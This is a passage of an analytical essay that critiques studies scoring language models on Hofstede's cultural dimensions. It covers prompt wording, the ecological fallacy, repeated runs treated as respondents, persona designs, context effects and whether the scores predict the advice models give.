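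Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, went further and reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant least important and 5 most important. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 with personas from Bangladesh, Germany and the United States. For GPT-4 in Bengali, the reversal moved the correlation with Bangladesh's Hofstede scores from 0.79 to −0.53. For GPT-4o in German, it had almost no effect (−0.26 and −0.20). These correlations compare how the six dimensions rank within one country, so their level depends on the constants, as it did for Cao and colleagues. But a large change between two versions of the same question still means that the answers changed.

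The researchers also let the models answer in their own words, telling them either to take a clear stance or to express themselves freely. GPT-4o then matched each reply to a survey option, and its matches agreed with those of human reviewers about 96% of the time. For the United States, correlations were higher for all five models with free answers (0.66 to 0.89) than with the standard options (0.09 to 0.49). For Bangladesh, fully free answers gave positive correlations in English and negative ones in Bengali for all five models.

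Kabir and colleagues concluded that models align better with cultures when they aren't forced to choose an option. The Hofstede results don't establish this, because the free-answer prompts also used a different question. In the standard version, a model playing a German man rated the importance of pleasant colleagues, while in the free version it gave its opinion of the claim that pleasant colleagues are "of utmost importance" to Germans. The free version is closer to a test of knowledge about Germany, and it starts from an extreme statement. Their comparison of countries on each dimension is weaker still, because they treat perfect rank correlations as statistically significant when three countries are too few for that, as in Masoud and colleagues' test.

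JEV was less sensitive to the form of the question. Reversing its answer scale changed the share of Hofstede's difference from 107% to 100% in English and from 69% to 72% in Arabic. The Saudi and American personas differed in broadly the same direction in all eight set-ups, but the share ranged from 87% to 107% in English and from 42% to 72% in Arabic. Without a persona, JEV's answers were closer to the American personas' than to the Saudi personas' in 15 of the 16 combinations of set-up and language. In the other, an Arabic version that asked which answer "this respondent" would choose, they were about halfway between the two.

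## Can a measure of countries describe a single model?

Hofstede found his dimensions only after he stopped comparing individuals. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, he recalled that he first tried to analyse the IBM answers person by person, and after "a long struggle" found they made much more sense as country averages. Among individuals, he wrote, answers to the questions that make up a dimension "usually do not correlate", and the relationship may even be reversed.

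The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of groups is also true of the individuals in them. Suppose three people in each of three countries answer two of the power distance items. For item 20, they rate how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). For item 7, they rate how important it is to be consulted by their boss, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of hardly any importance).

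| Country | Each person's answers to items 20 and 7 | Country averages |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | 2 and 2 |
| B | (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) | 3 and 3 |
| C | (3, 5), (4, 4), (5, 3) | 4 and 4 |

The correlation between the two items is 1 across the country averages, −1 within each country, and 0 across all nine people. The power distance formula multiplies the items by 25 and 35 and adds the results. This part of the score is 120, 180 and 240 for the three countries, which is a sensible order. For the three people in country A it is 130, 120 and 110, so the person who reports the least fear of bosses gets the highest power distance score.

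A score for one language model combines its answers to four questions in the same way. The formula treats the four answers as measures of the same dimension, and the evidence for that comes from differences between countries.

Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, describe cultural dimensions as group-level constructs that researchers create, unlike the traits that psychologists look for in individual minds. They argue that a dimension's items don't have to share a single underlying factor, and that the two fields therefore need different methods of validation. The poor reliability that Gerlach and Eriksson found in the VSM 2013 is still a problem under this view, because they calculated it from country averages, and Minkov and colleagues expect a dimension's variables to be statistically associated at that level.

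The fallacy is common in research on people too. Brewer and Venaik (2012), in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions*, criticised researchers and teachers for continuing to apply national dimensions to individuals. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) gives the example of claiming that American industrial relations are aggressive because the United States is a "masculine" country, which applies a national dimension to a group within the country. The conclusion doesn't follow and, according to the article, is also untrue.

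Taras and Steel (2009), in *Beyond Hofstede*, think that such warnings have become a taboo. They regard the ecological fallacy as one of several possible threats to a conclusion, and they cite a review in which analyses of groups and of individuals usually gave similar results. They recommend multilevel models, which estimate separately how answers vary between people and between countries. But they don't dispute Hofstede's reasoning about his own questionnaire, and they agree that the risk is greater with countries than with other groups, because national institutions can strengthen, cancel or reverse a relationship that holds among individuals.

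If Taras and Steel are right, researchers could test the objection by checking whether the four items of a dimension rise and fall together across many models. If they do, a model's score could be meaningful even though the formula came from countries. The studies described above mostly calculated dimension scores without first checking this.

Taras and Steel also found, in a meta-analysis of 508 studies, that 81% to 92% of the variation in cultural values was within countries, depending on the dimension. The standard deviation between country averages is therefore only about 0.3 to 0.5 times the standard deviation between people in the same country. With so much overlap, one person's answers are weak evidence of where that person comes from. Similarly, if a model's answers are closest to the American average, that is weak evidence that they are distinctively American.

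### What repeated runs measure

A researcher can reach the manual's minimum of 20 questionnaires by running the same model 20 times, as Luther and Brown did. But 20 people have different lives and opinions, while 20 runs of one prompt differ only in the words the software randomly picks. If the answers to an item have a standard deviation of s between runs, the average of n runs has a standard error of s/√n. Enough runs can make this error arbitrarily small, but it only measures how precisely we know the model's average answer to that prompt. In a survey of people, the same formula estimates how much the average would change with different respondents from the same country.

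A model's answers to a repeated question often vary little, so there is little noise to average out. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ran each question 12 times, and on average 87% of the valid answers matched the most common one, ranging from 76% for Llama 3.1 to 94% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. JEV's repeated answers were nearly identical.

Raising the temperature, as Luther and Brown did, makes the answers more varied without adding respondents. At temperature T, a model's probability for each option becomes proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the option's probability at temperature 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1. At temperature 2, these probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The standard deviation rises from 0.30 to 0.43, but the average answer also rises, from 2.10 to 2.25. On an item with a weight of 35,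 that changes the dimension score by about 5 points.

One argument for treating each run as a different person is that a model learns from text by many people, so each conversation might draw on a different one of them. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, adopted this assumption and compared the results with human data. He put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) in English, German and Czech. Each conversation covered the whole questionnaire and counted as one respondent.

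People's answers to different survey questions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across conversations for the models and across respondents for the people. He then measured the distance between these sets of correlations. Between human populations, the distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, even for pairs as different as the United States and Iran. Between models and people, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.1.

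When Mistral reasoned step by step and its answers were sampled at random, its average answers closely matched Americans', but its conversations did not behave like a sample of Americans. Its mean squared difference from American averages was 0.022, within the range between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). However, its correlation distance was 1.62, well outside the human range, and its answers were more strongly correlated with each other than people's are. Part of this could be an effect of the method, since a model's earlier answers remain in the conversation and it may stay consistent with them.

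The match on averages was fragile too. When Mistral always produced the most probable next word instead of sampling, its difference from the American averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188. The largest difference between any two of the human populations was 0.069, between Germany and Iran.

### Personas, groups of models and single respondents

Personas give a researcher respondents who differ in known ways. Asseri and Asseri matched their Saudi and American personas on age and gender, which is as close as these studies come to Hofstede's matched samples. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) argue that demographic details are only indirect proxies for values. They write descriptions of people's values from survey responses, sample these profiles from a target population, and combine a model's answers across them. In both designs, the scores describe a simulated population. Abels and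 colleagues' method may well predict a population's answers better, but some of the information then comes from the people surveyed, so a good match is weaker evidence of what the model contributed.

Another approach is to treat each model as a respondent and compare groups of models. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares American and Chinese models on debate statements, such as one proposing a shorter working year in developed countries. The two groups differed in much the same way as Hofstede's scores for the two countries do, and the paper concludes that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them.

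Each group contained only two models, and running each one five times doesn't produce ten independent respondents. With four models, the groups would separate perfectly on a given dimension by chance one time in three, or one time in six in the expected direction. Other evidence also suggests that models don't divide by country. Luther and Brown found DeepSeek's models closer to the United States than to China, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found similar leanings in all ten of their models, whichever country they came from. Models from different companies may also have learned from much of the same text, which would make them less independent than people.

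Matched samples are supposed to differ only in nationality, but a model has no nationality. Masoud and colleagues compared English answers with American scores partly because they assumed the models were developed in the United States. A model developed there can reasonably be labelled American, but it is not a member of the American population.

The remaining option is to treat one model as one respondent. This describes most studies of default answers most accurately, but Hofstede and Minkov rule out using the survey this way. The researcher can still report individual answers, for example that a model rates job security as very important, without combining them into a dimension score.

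### Whose values a question asks about

Respondents to the Values Survey Module rate how important things are to themselves. Cao and colleagues asked how important something was to an average Chinese person, which is a question about Chinese people. A model can answer it correctly because its training data included Hofstede's findings, or because it has absorbed a stereotype that happens to be right. Country personas are ambiguous in the same way, because a model can play a persona convincingly without having that persona's values.

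When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked Gemini to think of an ideal job from a Dutch person's perspective, it chose organising bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". Such crude answers can still produce the right number on a five-point scale.

Asking a model about itself causes a different problem, the mix of human and software answers described above. The two Claude models and Gemini seemed more likely than the others to answer as software.

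Without a perspective, models also refused more often or gave answers that didn't fit the scale. Overall, 90% of their answers were valid, compared with 97% for country personas in English. For GPT-4 the figures were 55% and 96%. The VSM item on national pride had the fewest valid answers. This item is part of the long-term orientation formula, so that score can't be calculated without an answer to it.

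To get usable replies from personas, the researchers began their prompts by acknowledging that the model was an AI without personal preferences or experiences and asking it not to repeat this. They used the answers to compare prompts and countries. They didn't read them as the model's own preferences, which would have been odd after that opening.

### Context and perspective

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, argue that a model can produce text from many perspectives and that the context selects one of them. They reject the idea that a model has one set of values that a questionnaire could reveal. On this view, no prompt is neutral, since even the choice of language affects which perspective appears. A model's default answers would be its answers in one particular context, and no more its own than the answers it gives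 in other contexts.

They tested this by giving GPT-3.5 the VSM in contexts that should have made no difference. In one experiment, the questions followed a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. In another, the questions appeared as an ordinary chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX. In a third, the questions followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a type of music, such as jazz or gospel. They repeated each questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answer options.

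Conversation topics and text formats each changed all six dimension scores by a statistically significant amount. The music paragraphs changed all but power distance and masculinity. Most of the changes would have been hard to predict, though some are easy to understand, such as a higher indulgence score after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar.

The significance tests compare these changes with the variation caused by reordering the options, so they don't show that the changes are large by human standards. Kovač and colleagues separately compared the changes with those in studies of people's values, and found that GPT-3.5's answers often changed much more between contexts than people's did over years of early adulthood. Newer models may be steadier. JEV's personas were steadier under different phrasings, but naming a nationality already fixes much of the perspective.

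Kovač and colleagues also tried to change the scores. They told 16 models to answer as someone who attached extreme importance to, for example, high individualism. They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the average score on the other dimensions from the score on the intended one. The best result on the VSM was 0.28, compared with 0.68 on a questionnaire about personal values. The two questionnaires use different scales, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a lower result on the VSM makes sense if its items are only loosely related to the ideas its dimensions are named after. For example, the formula gives a higher individualism score when job security matters less, but someone told to value individualism highly has no obvious reason to care less about job security.

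### Do the scores predict other behaviour?

Hofstede defends his country scores largely by pointing to what they predict. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he mentions more than 400 significant correlations between the first five dimensions and outside data. More individualist countries, for example, tend to be wealthier, and people there tend to walk faster. A model's scores would be easier to take seriously if they also predicted something outside the survey, such as the advice the model gives.

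Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, come closest to testing this. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ and Gemma for advice on everyday dilemmas, using 50 prompts for each of five dimensions (all but indulgence). Each prompt made the model choose a side, such as whether children fighting over toys should compete or negotiate. To represent 36 countries, the researchers either gave the model a persona in English or translated the prompt into a language closely tied to the country. They then correlated the models' choices with the countries' Hofstede scores. The table shows their published correlations, averaged over the five models.

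| Dimension | Country persona | Local language |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Masculinity | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Power distance | −0.16 | −0.21 |

Personas again did better than language alone, but only individualism and uncertainty avoidance showed much correlation with the countries' scores. On power distance, the advice had a slightly negative correlation. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that all five models consistently favoured long-term orientation, which would leave little variation between countries to correlate with those scores.

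The paper's text reports only one significant correlation, 0.71 for GPT-4o on individualism using widely spoken online languages, but its table marks 40 of 50 correlations as significant, including one of −0.03. With 36 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant, so the table's markings make sense only if the test counted thousands of individual answers as separate data points. This is the same mistake as counting runs as people. By the 36-country standard, 12 of the 50 would be significant, four of them in the wrong direction. If the coefficients were also calculated from individual answers, they probably understate the correlation across countries, because differences between the dilemmas add noise.

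The models gave individualist answers for the United States and collectivist ones for Japan, although the two countries have similar individualism scores in the recently revised data. Kharchenko and colleagues also suggest that inaccurate training data may explain this mismatch. But in Hofstede's original data the United States scored 91 and Japan 46, so by those scores the same answers would count as correct.

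These results show how well a model can adapt its advice to a country. The researchers didn't compare the advice with the models' own VSM scores, so the study doesn't show whether a model with a high individualism score gives more individualist advice. Libovický acknowledges a similar gap in survey-based evaluation generally, since a model may endorse a value when asked and still write text that reflects a different one.

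A single score may also average over large differences between topics. In *CDEval* (2023), a benchmark that replaces Hofstede's items with everyday choices in seven areas of life, GPT-4's uncertainty avoidance was markedly high on questions about wellness. The high score could come from training the model to be careful with health advice, and it wouldn't justify calling the model cautious in general.

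### Scores as a description of output

The best defence of these studies is that they describe how models answer, without claiming anything about inner values. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn call their approach purely descriptive. They record how a model's answers vary with language and perspective, and how closely those answers match the answers of people in different countries. Users encounter a model's output, so it is reasonable to want to know whether a new version answers differently from the old one, or whether it answers differently in Arabic. Researchers can study both questions without treating the model as a person or a country.

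Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show how useful such comparisons can be. They used *CDEval*'s questions to train copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end of each Hofstede dimension. Throughout training, they repeatedly tested which answers the models chose by default, how well the models could take the opposite side when instructed to, and how well they could identify which side each answer expressed.

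The default choices soon moved almost entirely to the trained side. The shift also appeared on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training, and in answers the models gave in their own words. So a change measured with Hofstede-based questions can extend well beyond the questionnaire. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify the matching answer. Training them further only to identify that answer restored much of this ability and left the default choices mostly unchanged. A model's default answers and its knowledge of other views can therefore change separately, so researchers who measure one shouldn't draw conclusions about the other.

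This is stronger evidence than most VSM studies provide, partly because each question offers two actions that clearly stand for opposite ends of a dimension. The researchers could therefore count choices without a formula or an additive constant. They also compared each model with earlier versions of itself, so they did not need a national benchmark.

The VSM can support similar comparisons if the researcher keeps the items, translation and settings the same, repeats the test with several wordings, and reports the individual answers as well as the dimension scores. Differences between country personas can also show how well a model reproduces the national differences that Hofstede recorded, as long as nobody presents the result as the model's own values. The objections are much more serious when researchers use a model's default answers to give it a nationality or a power distance score of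 its own. That use requires the items to belong together within a model, which remains largely untested. It also requires the answers to hold across contexts and the model to be comparable with a sample of people, and the evidence is against both, at least for the older models that researchers tested.
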